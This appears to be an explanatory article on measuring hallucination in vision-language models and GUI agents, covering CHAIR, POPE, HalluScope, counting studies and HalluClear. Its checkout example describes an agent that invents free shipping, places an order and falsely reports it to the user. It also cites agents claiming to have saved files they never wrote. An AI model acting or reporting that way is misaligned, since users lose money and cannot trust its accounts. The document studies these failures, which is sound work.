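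CHAIRₛ is especially sensitive to caption length. If each mention has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption that mentions three objects has a 27% chance of containing an error and one that mentions ten has a 65% chance. CHAIRᵢ is 10% in both cases.

Description length matters when comparing models from different periods. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found false objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, which averaged about nine words. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* reported false objects in 26.8% to 71.2% of descriptions by six models from 2023. Those descriptions averaged 63 to 110 words. The shares of mentioned objects that were false were much closer, at 5.4% to 12.9% in 2018 and 7.3% to 16.5% in 2023.

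The 2023 study also asked four of its models for short captions. For LLaVA, the share of captions with a false object fell from 54.0% to 33.3%, but the share of mentioned objects that were false barely changed, from 11.3% to 10.5%. For mPLUG-Owl, the share of captions with a false object fell from 71.2% to 14.6%, and the share of mentioned objects that were false fell from 16.5% to 7.1%. Shorter captions therefore made some models more accurate per object, but only gave others fewer chances to be wrong.

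Reporting recall alongside CHAIR helps show whether a model names fewer absent objects only because it says less. In *Who Brings the Frisbee*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried different prompts on InstructBLIP, a 2023 model. Describing only the background reduced CHAIRₛ from 58.6% to 11.2%, but recall also fell, from 73.1% to 41.0%. Combining separate descriptions of the foreground and background gave a CHAIRₛ of 27.4% and a recall of 68.7%. The combined description is probably better for most purposes than the background-only one, despite its higher CHAIRₛ. *Watch Closely* (2025) also reports recall and description length alongside CHAIR.

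Qiu and colleagues found the same trade-off between models. Emu2 was correct on 94.2% of the objects it named but covered only 14.1% of those present, while GPT-4V was correct on 61.6% and covered 38.8%. Which is better depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired people preferred fuller captions and others more accurate ones.

### Comparing the errors with co-occurrence counts

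To find out whether the assistant's false reports tend to be of expected objects, the tester also has to count the absent objects that the assistant did not mention. In the invented collection of 800 photos, 50 show a plate without a cup and 650 show neither. If the assistant reports a cup in 10 of the 50 and 13 of the 650, its false report rates are 20% and 2%, so it is ten times as likely to report an absent cup when the photo shows a plate. The tester could not see this from a list of the 23 false reports, since more than half come from photos without a plate.

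*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* took a different approach. It used descriptions of 5,000 COCO photos by MiniGPT-4 and gave each description a co-occurrence score:

CoScore = Σᵢ Σⱼ |S(i) ∩ S(j)| / (|S(i)| + |S(j)|)

Here i runs over the false objects in the description, j over all the other objects in it, and S(i) is the set of descriptions that mention i. A pair of objects that always appear together contributes 0.5. If 100 descriptions mention a plate, 100 mention a cup and 50 mention both, the pair contributes 0.25.

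Descriptions with false objects scored higher, but this is weak evidence. As printed, the formula gives zero to any description without a false object, so this result was almost certain. The researchers may have calculated the score differently. Even then, a sum of this kind grows with the number of objects in the description, and longer descriptions have more chances for errors.

The study also examined uncertainty, measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the object's name. In MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 200 photos, false objects mostly had high uncertainty. In one example, "window" had a probability of 0.15 and "book" had 0.17, and the model invented a window, stating without qualification, "There is a window in the background." The third factor was position. False objects clustered towards the end of the text.

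For six models, the study then calculated how many objects were false among those with above-average co-occurrence scores, those with above-average uncertainty, and those mentioned late in the description. The table lists these figures next to the overall share of false objects, which comes from a different set of COCO photos.

| Model (2023) | All objects | High co-occurrence | High uncertainty | Late in the text |
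|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.3% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 22.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.2% | 21.3% | 14.7% | 38.9% |
| MMGPT | 11.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| LLaVA | 11.3% | 24.3% | 10.3% | 33.1% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 13.7% | 29.5% | 17.8% | 44.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 16.5% | 12.8% | 22.9% | 25.9% |

Objects mentioned late in a description had the highest share of errors in every model. High co-occurrence was associated with a much higher share of errors in three models, no difference in MMGPT, and a lower share in mPLUG-Owl. The co-occurrence results are also the least certain, because the paper's text describes a count of objects while its formula counts whole descriptions.

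The researchers also trained a model to rewrite false descriptions. When they left co-occurrence out of its training, the share of captions with a false object rose from 19.7% to 22.6%, but the share of mentioned objects that were false stayed at 4.9%. The study supports some role for co-occurrence, but a smaller and less consistent one than its list of three factors suggests.

### Words that accompany false objects

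In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that the dining table was the most frequently invented object in almost every model. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before it, as in "sitting on top of a table". The word "kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and descriptions of cat photos tended to include invented laptops.

They also tested models on a version of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. Three of the four models mentioned more absent objects than on the ordinary test. For one, the share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The fourth improved, but its object detector had been trained on the test photos. This comes close to a direct test of learned co-occurrence, although the training and test photos also differed in other ways.

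Huang and colleagues looked for "hallucinatory-inducing words", which are correctly named objects that often appear in the same description as false ones. They used AMBER, a set of photos that people labeled with the objects present and the objects models are likely to invent. For InstructBLIP, the most frequent of these words were "tree" (60 cases), "water" (52), "sky" (32), "beach" (31) and "road" (31). The list for mPLUG-Owl2 was similar, with "people" in place of "sky". Most of these words describe a setting. The paper's title refers to a photo of a boy running across a green field, for which InstructBLIP described a nonexistent frisbee in his hand.

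These counts don't establish that the objects induced the errors, because trees and water are common in outdoor photos and would accompany many errors by chance. Huang and colleagues also digitally removed the suspected inducing object from each photo. In InstructBLIP, the share of false objects then rose from 9.0% to 11.7% on AMBER and fell from 16.1% to 15.0% on COCO. They suggest that traces left by the editing may have caused new errors, so the test is inconclusive.

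False objects also came in groups. In InstructBLIP's descriptions, "people" appeared with another false object 68 times, "person" 41 times and "cup" 26 times. Again, some of this is chance. If a model falsely mentions a cup in 10% of its descriptions and a bottle in 10%, it will falsely mention both in 1% even if the errors are unrelated. A difficult photo could also cause both errors.

Rohrbach and colleagues had stronger evidence that one error can lead to another. They prevented a captioning model from naming absent objects, then compared its captions with the unrestricted ones. After the unrestricted model named an absent object, the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time. Not all of these changes were errors, but sometimes naming an absent cat led the model to name an absent chair, or naming an absent dog led it to name an absent frisbee.

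### When the objects are real but the action is not

A description can be false even if every object it mentions is in the photo. If the photo shows a chef leaning against a counter, CHAIR counts no error in "a chef is cooking" because the chef is present. To catch the error, a tester has to extract the relation as well as the nouns, for example as (chef, cooking, food), and check the whole statement against the photo.

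Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied three patterns that could produce such errors:

- **Subject and relation:** chefs usually cook. The chef illustrates the statistic and is not an error that Wu and colleagues observed.
- **Relation and object:** people with bikes are usually riding them. LLaVA-1.5 had trouble distinguishing someone riding a bike from someone walking one.
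- **Two relations:** a man who swings a bat is often also standing in dirt. Shown a person holding a hair dryer without using it, LLaVA said that the person was drying her hair.

The tests used yes-or-no questions, so the results may not carry over directly to free descriptions. When an image showed a man swinging a bat, LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to falsely answer "yes" about relations that often accompanied "man swings bat". Another photo showed a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball. LLaVA agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when the question said "cat". The photo was the same, so the wording must have made the difference.

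All four models in the study were less accurate on relations (69% to 79%) than on objects (77% to 87%). Wu and colleagues link this to the training data, since COCO captions average 3.6 object words but only 1.3 relation words.

### Choosing photos that invite the error

Random photos are an inefficient test because most contain the objects that people would expect. Qiu and colleagues instead searched GQA, a collection of photos with detailed labels, for scenes with a usual companion missing. They calculated how often each feature accompanies an object:

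P(feature | object) = photos with both / photos with the object

They then picked objects with strong associations and looked for photos that showed each object with something unusual but without the things that usually appear with it. For example, a photo might show a dining table with a saddle on it and no chairs. They used the same approach for relations. For attributes such as colour, they used the statistics to find suitable photos online.

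Conditional probability treats common objects differently from NPMI. In the invented collection, a cup and a person each appear in half of the plate photos, so both have a conditional probability of 0.5, but the cup's NPMI with a plate is 0.5 and the person's is 0. Conditional probability is the better guide to where a guess would go wrong, because it gives the chance that the object is in a plate photo before the photo is examined. NPMI shows whether the object is more or less likely to appear when a plate is present.

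On 50 photos selected in this way, 72.1% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 named were correct, compared with 84.5% on 50 random photos. The differences for InstructBLIP and GPT-4V were only 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points. The selected photos also contained 1.69 more objects on average, so clutter may explain part of the drop. A fairer comparison would match the two sets for the number and size of objects.

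### How far the rates have fallen

Chen and colleagues tested older and newer models on the same 5,000 COCO photos. Of the objects named by the three 2023 models (InstructBLIP and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5), 22.8% to 26.2% were not in the photos. The share was 18.3% for InternVL2-8B (2024), 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) and 15.1% for the newer Gemma 4 E4B. Compared with the average of the 2023 models, the rate was about a sixth lower for Qwen3-VL and about two fifths lower for Gemma 4.

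These percentages are higher than those in many other papers because Chen and colleagues counted only the first mention of each object, which leaves out the repeat mentions that real objects tend to get. Comparing Gemma 4's 15.1% with the 14.9% that *Causal-LLaVA* reported for LLaVA-1.5 would wrongly suggest that nothing had improved since 2023.

Shorter or more cautious descriptions could account for some of the fall. The newer models are also small and open, so their rates are a poor guide to those of the much larger commercial assistants. Researchers working on remedies have been slow to move on from the older models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) still tested its method on descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, where the method reduced the share of false objects to 10.0% and 14.2%.

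Some evidence suggests that newer models make the same kind of mistake. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) ran CHAIR on 5,000 descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model from 2025, and found that the names of false objects depended less on the image than the names of real ones did. The paper attributes this to over-reliance on language priors, but false objects also tend to come later in a description, which could explain it too.

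## Testing answers to questions about images

Questions let a tester choose which objects to ask about and compare the answers for expected and unexpected ones. But the wording of a question also carries information, so an assistant can sometimes answer from it without using the image.

Models could answer some questions in early test sets without using the image. Asked for the colour of a banana, a model could answer "yellow" and usually be right. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues responded with balanced pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. The problem persisted, and *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from VQA-CP, a 2018 test that exposed models exploiting correlations between questions and answers, to recent tests of large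 vision-language models.

### POPE and the dining table

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE because they found CHAIR unstable. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning could double a model's score. A POPE question has a fixed form, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the answer needs no word matching. The usual version has 500 COCO photos with six questions each, three about objects in the photo and three about absent ones. It comes in three sets, which differ only in how they select the absent objects:

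- **Random:** any objects that are not in the photo.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often accompany the things in the photo.

The adversarial set came from a finding about which objects 2023 models invented. In photos with a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables in COCO made up 56% to 66% of the invented objects, depending on the model. If models invented all objects equally often, any ten of COCO's 80 categories would account for 12.5%. However, the ten most common objects in COCO made up 42% to 55% of the invented objects across all photos. Much of the dining-table result may therefore come from models naming common objects regardless of what is in the photo.

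POPE's adversarial set has the same ambiguity because it ranks objects by how often they appear together, without correcting for how common each object is. In the invented collection of 800 photos, a cup and a person would get the same rank for appearing with a plate.

A model may also say "yes" to everything. On the random set, mPLUG-Owl correctly confirmed 99.5% of the objects that were present but also reported 93% of the absent ones. Co-occurrence can't explain those false reports, since the absent objects had no special connection to the photos. A false report rate for expected objects is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for random ones.

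The comparison is more informative for newer models. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 open models on all three sets, and every model made the fewest false reports on the random set and the most on the adversarial set. Ovis2-8B, one of the best, falsely reported 1.5% of the random objects, 4.9% of the popular ones and 8.8% of the adversarial ones. For InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which said "yes" more readily, the rates were 7.1%, 21.3% and 33.7%. Since the photos and the form of the question were the same, the choice of object must account for the increase. In both models, about half of the increase from random to adversarial objects was already present with the popular objects.

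### When the label is wrong

Some of these "yes" answers were correct, but POPE marked them wrong because it takes its answers from the COCO labels, which omit some objects in the photos. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photos by consensus and found that the original labelers had missed people in the background, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin strip of carrot in a coleslaw.

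| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (all sets) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Expected objects are more likely than random ones to be somewhere in the photo, so a test that asks about them will include more objects that the labellers missed. About 140 of the 1,500 "no" labels in POPE's adversarial set are wrong or ambiguous, which is more than the 132 answers from Ovis2-8B that were scored as false reports. The two groups may not overlap much, but POPE can't measure very precisely how often a good model falsely reports expected objects.

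Wrong "yes" labels usually came from mistaking one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or a mouse and keyboard for a laptop. Models that made the same mistake were marked correct. With the corrected labels, the number of false reports almost doubled for most models on the random set but fell slightly on the adversarial set. The corrections also changed the ranking on F1, POPE's main score, which combines the accuracy of a model's "yes" answers with the share of present objects it confirms. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth on the average F1 across the three sets.

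Better labelling can't settle every case. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) describes an earlier correction of POPE and gives the example of a table with a bag on it but no food. People found it hard to decide whether this was a dining table. A tester should leave such ambiguous objects out of the test.

### Four questions about one photo

POPE tests whether an assistant can tell if an object is in an image. People more often ask presupposing questions, which assume the object is there, such as "What colour is the chair?" If there is no chair, the assistant should say so. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) treats this as a different demand from judging whether an object is present, because the assistant has to notice an assumption it wasn't asked to check.

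Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope that tests both. Each photo comes with four questions. In their example, a baseball scene, the questions are:

1. "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" The bat is present.
2. "Is a statue present in the image?" The statue is a random absent object.
3. "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" The cap is an expected absent object.
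4. "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" This question presupposes the cap.

To build the set, they first selected COCO photos with captions as different from one another as possible. They listed the objects in each photo using either the COCO labels or Florence-2, an object detector, which gave two sets of 3,000 images. A second detector then searched for each object. They counted the object as absent if this detector found no match, and as present if it found one with high confidence. In doubtful cases, they showed Qwen2-VL-7B the relevant part of the photo with a description of the whole and asked whether the object was there. They discarded photos with fewer than three confirmed objects.

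They then gave every absent candidate c a score for how well it fits the scene:

score(c) = Σₛ max(PMI(c, s), 0)

Here s runs over the objects confirmed in the photo. Unlike POPE's ranking, this one separates the cup from the person, because in the invented collection a plate adds 2 to the cup's score and nothing to the person's. The score is a sum, so an object that goes with several things in the photo scores higher than an object that goes with just one. The expected absent object is the highest-scoring candidate that passes the check for absence, and the present object is the one in the photo most strongly associated with that absent object.

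On the COCO-label set, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about objects that were present. When asked whether an absent object was present, it falsely said yes for 2.1% of random objects and 13.2% of expected ones. When the question presupposed that an expected object was present, the false-report rate was 40.7%.

| Model | Image set | Present | Random absent | Expected absent | Presupposing |
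|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | both | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Molmo-7B-D (2024) | COCO labels | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | COCO labels | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | both | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

All four models were less accurate when the absent object was expected in the scene, and less accurate still when the question presupposed that it was there. Khayatan and colleagues report in a footnote that a small Qwen3-VL model scored 81.6% on the presupposing questions, so newer training seems to help considerably. Recent models can still do badly on direct questions. InternVL3.5-8B (2025) averaged 96.4% on present and random absent objects in the COCO-label set but scored only 64.9% on expected absent ones.

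Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' vision is good enough and that learned expectations cause most of the errors on the third question. The scores support this only in part, because an expected absent object often resembles something in the image. In their baseball example, the object detector initially reported a baseball cap, and the verification step removed it. An unexpected object, such as a statue, is much easier to rule out. The comparison between Qwen models is also not quite fair, because Qwen2-VL-7B helped decide which objects were absent and was then scored against those labels. This may be why it did better on expected absent objects than its successor.

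The scoring of the fourth question is lenient. GPT5-mini, a language model, judges whether the response indicates that the object is present, and an answer that never mentions the object counts as a correct rejection. An assistant that replies "Red" to a question about an absent chair could therefore get credit. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) is stricter. It uses questions such as whether an absent object is above or below a real one, and accepts only answers that reject the assumption, decline the comparison or say that the object is missing. Two Qwen3-VL models passed 81.4% and 88.4% of these questions.

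### Why the wording can do more harm than the scene

Part of the explanation may be that a question is evidence. People rarely ask about the colour of a cup unless there is one. In the earlier example of a dim photo of a dining table, the odds of a cup were 0.33 after weighing the picture correctly. Suppose that people ask "What colour is the cup?" 20 times as often about photos with a cup as about photos without one. The odds then become:

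0.33 × 20 ≈ 6.7

This is a probability of 0.87, up from 0.25. In this invented case the question affects the probability far more than the setting, which on its own gave odds of 1.5. An observer who trusted the questioner would expect a cup even after giving the photo its full weight. With a clear photo that favoured "no cup" by 50 to 1, the same question would raise the probability only to 0.38, so trusting the questioner doesn't justify a false report when the table is in plain view.

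The expected form of the answer probably matters too. "No" is one of two obvious replies to "Is there a cup?", but the expected reply to "What colour is the cup?" is a colour, and naming any colour implies that there is a cup. To reject that assumption, the assistant has to give a different kind of answer.

*Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) provides good evidence that models often have the ability to reject the assumption but do not use it. While answering questions, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 of 150 false assumptions. When asked only to check what each question assumed, the same model caught 138. The separate check also had a cost, since it wrongly objected to 4% of sound questions on this practice set and to 13% on the benchmark that the set imitated.

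HalluScope can't show how much of the harm comes from the wording alone, because it includes no question that presupposes a random absent object. If Qwen2-VL-7B answered "What is the statue made of?" as readily as the question about the cap, the wording would be enough to cause the error. If it nearly always replied that there was no statue, the harm would come from wording and expectation together. The fourth question also calls for a free answer and sometimes adds details, such as a batter wearing the cap, while the other three end with an instruction to say only yes or no. Khayatan and colleagues used similar questions to train models to reject false assumptions, in a method they call HalluVL-DPO.

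### Familiar things with an unfamiliar part

A related test keeps the wording neutral and changes the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known subjects and asked models to count. They gave dogs a fifth leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from the starting position in chess. All five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) identified the unaltered subjects and counted correctly every time. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers were the correct counts for the unaltered subjects.

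This average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored 51%, roughly what guessing would give. Without those questions, the average falls to about 11%, and accuracy on animal legs was only 2%. When asked to rate their own answers, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 gave an average confidence of 91% but got 18% right.

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds, and accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points to 38.14%. They counted much of what identifies the subject as background, and in some animal images they kept only the lower half with the legs. The gain suggests that recognising a familiar subject triggers the usual answer, although cropping also makes the parts easier to see. The share of usual answers fell by twice as much as accuracy rose, which means that many of the answers that replaced them were also wrong.

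These tests measure memorised attributes, which are closely related to object co-occurrence. Plates often appear without cups, but dogs in ordinary photos almost always have four legs, so the expectation of four legs is much stronger. A model that miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog may still correctly report that a table has no cup, so a low score on altered animals does not estimate how often an assistant reports tableware that isn't there.

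### Newer models and missing parts

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models and a better human comparison. In each of their 554 image pairs, one image shows a subject with its usual number of parts, and the other is an edited copy with a different number, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in mid-2026. The results don't cover the flagship models released since.

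The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the edits were easy to see. The expected number was always one of the three wrong options in the multiple-choice questions, so by chance it would have accounted for about a third of errors. It accounted for 77%, and for about 74% when the models had to write the number themselves.

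The largest models did not do best on edited images. Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on them, behind two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), although it had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on edited images by only 3.8 points on average. The scores are much higher than those Vo and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different images, subjects and answer formats, so the difference does not measure progress.

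The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the edit removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it added them. Removing a part is the closest these tests come to the missing cup, since the model reports something that is usually present but is absent from the image. An extra ear is easier to detect than a missing leg because it appears in the image. The usual answer may be more reasonable than it seems, because a question about how many legs a dog "has" could be taken to include one that is out of sight. Asking how many legs are visible would remove this ambiguity.

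Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". Accuracy hardly changed, so the picture alone was evidently enough to trigger the expectation. This fits with the HalluScope results, since replacing a name does not change the question's assumptions.

As a deliberate stress test, Sun and colleagues mentioned the usual expectation in their prompts before asking about an altered image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. These drops combine the effects of the reminder and the models' learned priors, so they can't show what the models would have done without the reminder.

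### A question set for one image

Six questions about a single image are enough to separate the main influences. The photo from the opening case shows a plate, a fork, a knife and a napkin, but no cup. An umbrella can serve as the random absent object.

| Question | Correct answer | What an error may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fork in the picture? | Yes | poor vision, or a habit of saying "no" |
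| Is there an umbrella in the picture? | No | a habit of saying "yes" |
| Is there a cup in the picture? | No | expectation, or something that looks like a cup |
| What colour is the napkin? | Its colour | poor vision, or too much suspicion of the question |
| What colour is the umbrella? | There is no umbrella | deference to the wording |
| What colour is the cup? | There is no cup | wording, expectation or both |

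HalluScope has no question like the one about the umbrella's colour, which assumes an umbrella that is not in the image. The question about the napkin's colour asks about an object that is in the image, so an assistant that rejects every question will get it wrong.

Two people should first check that the photo really has no cup, not even a rim at the edge or a reflection in the knife. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, because an assistant that has just denied the cup can draw on that denial when asked about the colour. It is better not to demand a one-word answer, which leaves no room to decline or express doubt. The tester can record each reply as asserting the cup, denying it or declining to answer, and count a bare "white" as asserting it.

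One photo gives only six answers, too few to estimate a rate. With a few hundred photos, the tester can subtract the false report rate for random objects, such as umbrellas, from the rate for expected ones, such as cups, separately for the direct and the presupposing questions. If the difference is much larger for the presupposing questions, the wording is increasing the effect of expectation. The random objects should be about as large and as easy to recognise as the expected ones, or the difference will partly reflect how well the assistant can see them.

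## Testing agents that read screens

A screen-reading agent uses screenshots or interface data to report on software or operate it. Its false reports can do more harm than a wrong caption because the agent acts on them. They are also harder to catch, since the screen soon changes and the user may see only a final summary.

### One missing line at the checkout

The agent works in a loop. It captures the screen, reads it, decides what to do, acts, and starts again with the new screen. When the task ends, it reports to the user. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, write one step of the loop as:

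a = π(q, I, H)

Here q is the user's instruction, I is the current screenshot, H is the history of earlier steps, π is the model and a is the next action. (GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows and buttons on a screen.)

Suppose a user writes, "Order this kettle if shipping is free. Otherwise, ask me first." The checkout page shows the kettle at €40, the user's address and a button to place the order, but no shipping line or total. The agent notes, "Kettle €40, free shipping", because checkout pages usually have a shipping line, which often reads "free".

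That note is now part of the agent's history. The user's condition appears to be met, so the agent clicks the button. The next page gives only an order number, and the agent's only source on shipping is its own note. The agent tells the user, "I ordered the kettle for €40 with free shipping," but the shop's invoice adds €6 for shipping.

The agent misreported the screen only once, but the error led to a purchase and then to a false summary. If the shop had charged nothing, the summary would have been correct only by luck. To be honest with the user, the agent should have scrolled down to look for a shipping line and, if it found none, written, "The page doesn't show a shipping cost, so I haven't placed the order."

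### Eight types of error

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of three agents on recorded phone tasks into eight types. The first four concern perception and the rest concern reasoning. The examples here apply these types to the checkout page.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Screen state | acts while the page is still loading |
| Element existence | reports a shipping line that is not there |
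| Element attribute | takes "Save for later" for the order button |
| Element relation | reads another item's price as the kettle's |
| Instruction | skips a step that the user spelled out |
| Context | decides to ask the user, then places the order |
| Logic | concludes from the €40 price that shipping is free |
| Fact | invents a law that requires free shipping |

In Jin and colleagues' example of an invented element, the task was to return to the previous screen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a back arrow in the bottom left corner and tapped an empty area. The researchers attribute this to "semantic priors". That is plausible, since many apps have a back arrow, but the instruction to go back also suggests one, and one example isn't enough to separate the two influences.

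An action counts as hallucinated if the agent preferred it to the best available action and it was worse by more than a set margin. "Best" means best for someone who has only the instruction, the history and the screenshot, without the page's code or knowledge of what happens next. Errors that nobody could have avoided with that information therefore don't count. Nobody can calculate the best action exactly, so the choices of human experts with the same limited view stand in for it.

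The exclusion matters because different situations can produce the same screenshot. The checkout page would look the same whether the shop charged €6 for shipping or nothing. An agent can't tell which is true, but it can admit that, so the exclusion also works for testing honesty.

The focus on actions is less suited to testing honest reporting. The judges' instructions allow a verdict of "No Fatal Hallucination" if a false statement is too mild to affect the decision. If the user had asked for the kettle with no condition about shipping, clicking the order button would be correct, and the agent could pass despite having falsely reported free shipping. A test of honest reporting would have to count that statement as an error.

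### Which judges to trust

Jin and colleagues tested other models as judges before using them. They labelled a set of agent responses by hand, allowing up to three acceptable error types for each. A candidate judge gave each response one label and scored a point if it matched any of the accepted types. Gemini 3 Flash scored 81.4%, Seed-1.8 68.8% and Qwen3-VL Plus 60.0%. On the easier question of whether a response contained any hallucination, they scored 89.8%, 78.7% and 76.0% respectively.

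These scores may be somewhat generous. When several judges missed the same case, the researchers reread it and could change the label if they all found the judges' reasoning sound. This may well have corrected poor labels, as the researchers argue, but it also let the judges' answers influence the key used to mark them. Agreement also depended on who labelled the cases. Seed-1.8 identified the type correctly in 73.6% of one annotator's cases and 52.5% of another's.

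The three judges then assessed agents on a shared pool of tasks, before and after extra training:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

The pool consists of tasks that tend to cause errors, so these percentages do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. GUI-Owl's starting rate also depends heavily on the judge.

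Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most common perception errors involved relations between elements, not invented elements. UI-TARS, a model built to operate software, made fewer perception errors but more reasoning errors, especially ignoring instructions. The breakdown by type is approximate because the judges had to name only the first error they found, and they checked perception before reasoning.

### What 9,000 examples changed

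The agent trained on 3,000 worked examples and then on 6,000 reinforcement learning tasks, in which it tried out responses and a program rewarded the better ones. The agent learned to describe the screen, relate it to the task, choose an action and then check that the action matched its reasoning.

Ordinary training on worked examples, without this structure, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 57.5% to 39.2%, more than half of the total improvement. Adding the structure lowered it to 29.3%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 25.0%.

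The reward depended on the format of the response and on whether the action matched a reference, but not on whether the description of the screen was true. The judges also saw the reference action, so they may have been more lenient towards an agent that had only become better at choosing actions. To discourage this, Jin and colleagues had included valid alternatives to the reference action when they tested the judges. The drop in errors is large under all three judges, but it does not show how much more truthful the agents' descriptions became.

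### When the tools supply the wrong evidence

HalluClear assumes the screenshot is current and complete. But screen-capture software can deliver an old or incomplete picture, and an agent that reads it perfectly will still make a false report.

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined the tools that connect models to live screens. They confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents. Of these, 88 were observation failures, in which the agent started from a wrong, outdated or partial record of the screen. The rest arose in planning (104), execution (82) and feedback (61). In 119 of the 335, the agent did something wrong with no signal to stop.

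Several failures can be explained without a learned prior. One tool in the agent Clevrr-Computer always reported the screen size as 1920 × 1080, whatever the real size was. UI-TARS-desktop tried to send a message, but its own transparent status window covered the "send" button and intercepted the click. SeeAct missed a table column that it could have reached by scrolling sideways and concluded that nothing matched its target, an error that resembles a false denial. The agent cua received confirmation that a key press had succeeded before the screen had updated, so its next screenshot showed the old state.

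Other cases are harder to classify. The agent gemini-browser said it had saved a file when it had not written one, and AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen where its detector had found only 66. Shao and colleagues call these observation hallucinations and trace them to a missing check in the software. Such a check would have stopped the error, but its absence doesn't explain why the model made the claim. The model may have learned that a request to save a file usually ends with a saved file, or it may have lost track of what it had done.

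Shao and colleagues were looking for tool faults, and whenever they confirmed one, they checked the other 39 agents for it, so the figure of 88 in 335 is not an estimate of how often either cause occurs.

To separate the causes, an investigator needs to know what was on the live page, what the model received and what it reported. Four versions of the checkout case show how these combine:

| Live page | What the model received | Report | Where the error arose |
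|---|---|---|---|
| No shipping line | The same page | "Free shipping" | In the model |
| Shipping €6 | An old screenshot showing free shipping | "Free shipping" | In the capture |
| Shipping €6, out of view | Only the top of the page | "Free shipping" | In the model, after an incomplete capture |
| Order failed | A message that the order succeeded | "Order placed" | In the tool's message |

Only the first and third rows could reflect a co-occurrence prior, and even there the model may have misread something else on the page. The agent's software therefore has to save the exact images and messages it sends to the model. Some agents, such as *Coati* (2026), already keep part of this record to check actions against interface data. OpenAI's tests with deliberately broken tools address the related question of whether a model admits that a tool has failed.

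### Why click accuracy is a separate measure

Developers often judge screen-reading agents by whether they click in the right place. In the HalluClear experiments, click accuracy sometimes fell even as agents hallucinated less, so the two can't be treated as one measure. Ordinary training on the worked examples cut the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 18 percentage points, but its click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with large, crowded screens from professional software, fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. UI-TARS showed the same pattern, with its hallucination rate falling from 41.3% to 35.8% and its click accuracy from 43.8% to 39.6%. The full training improved both measures for both agents.

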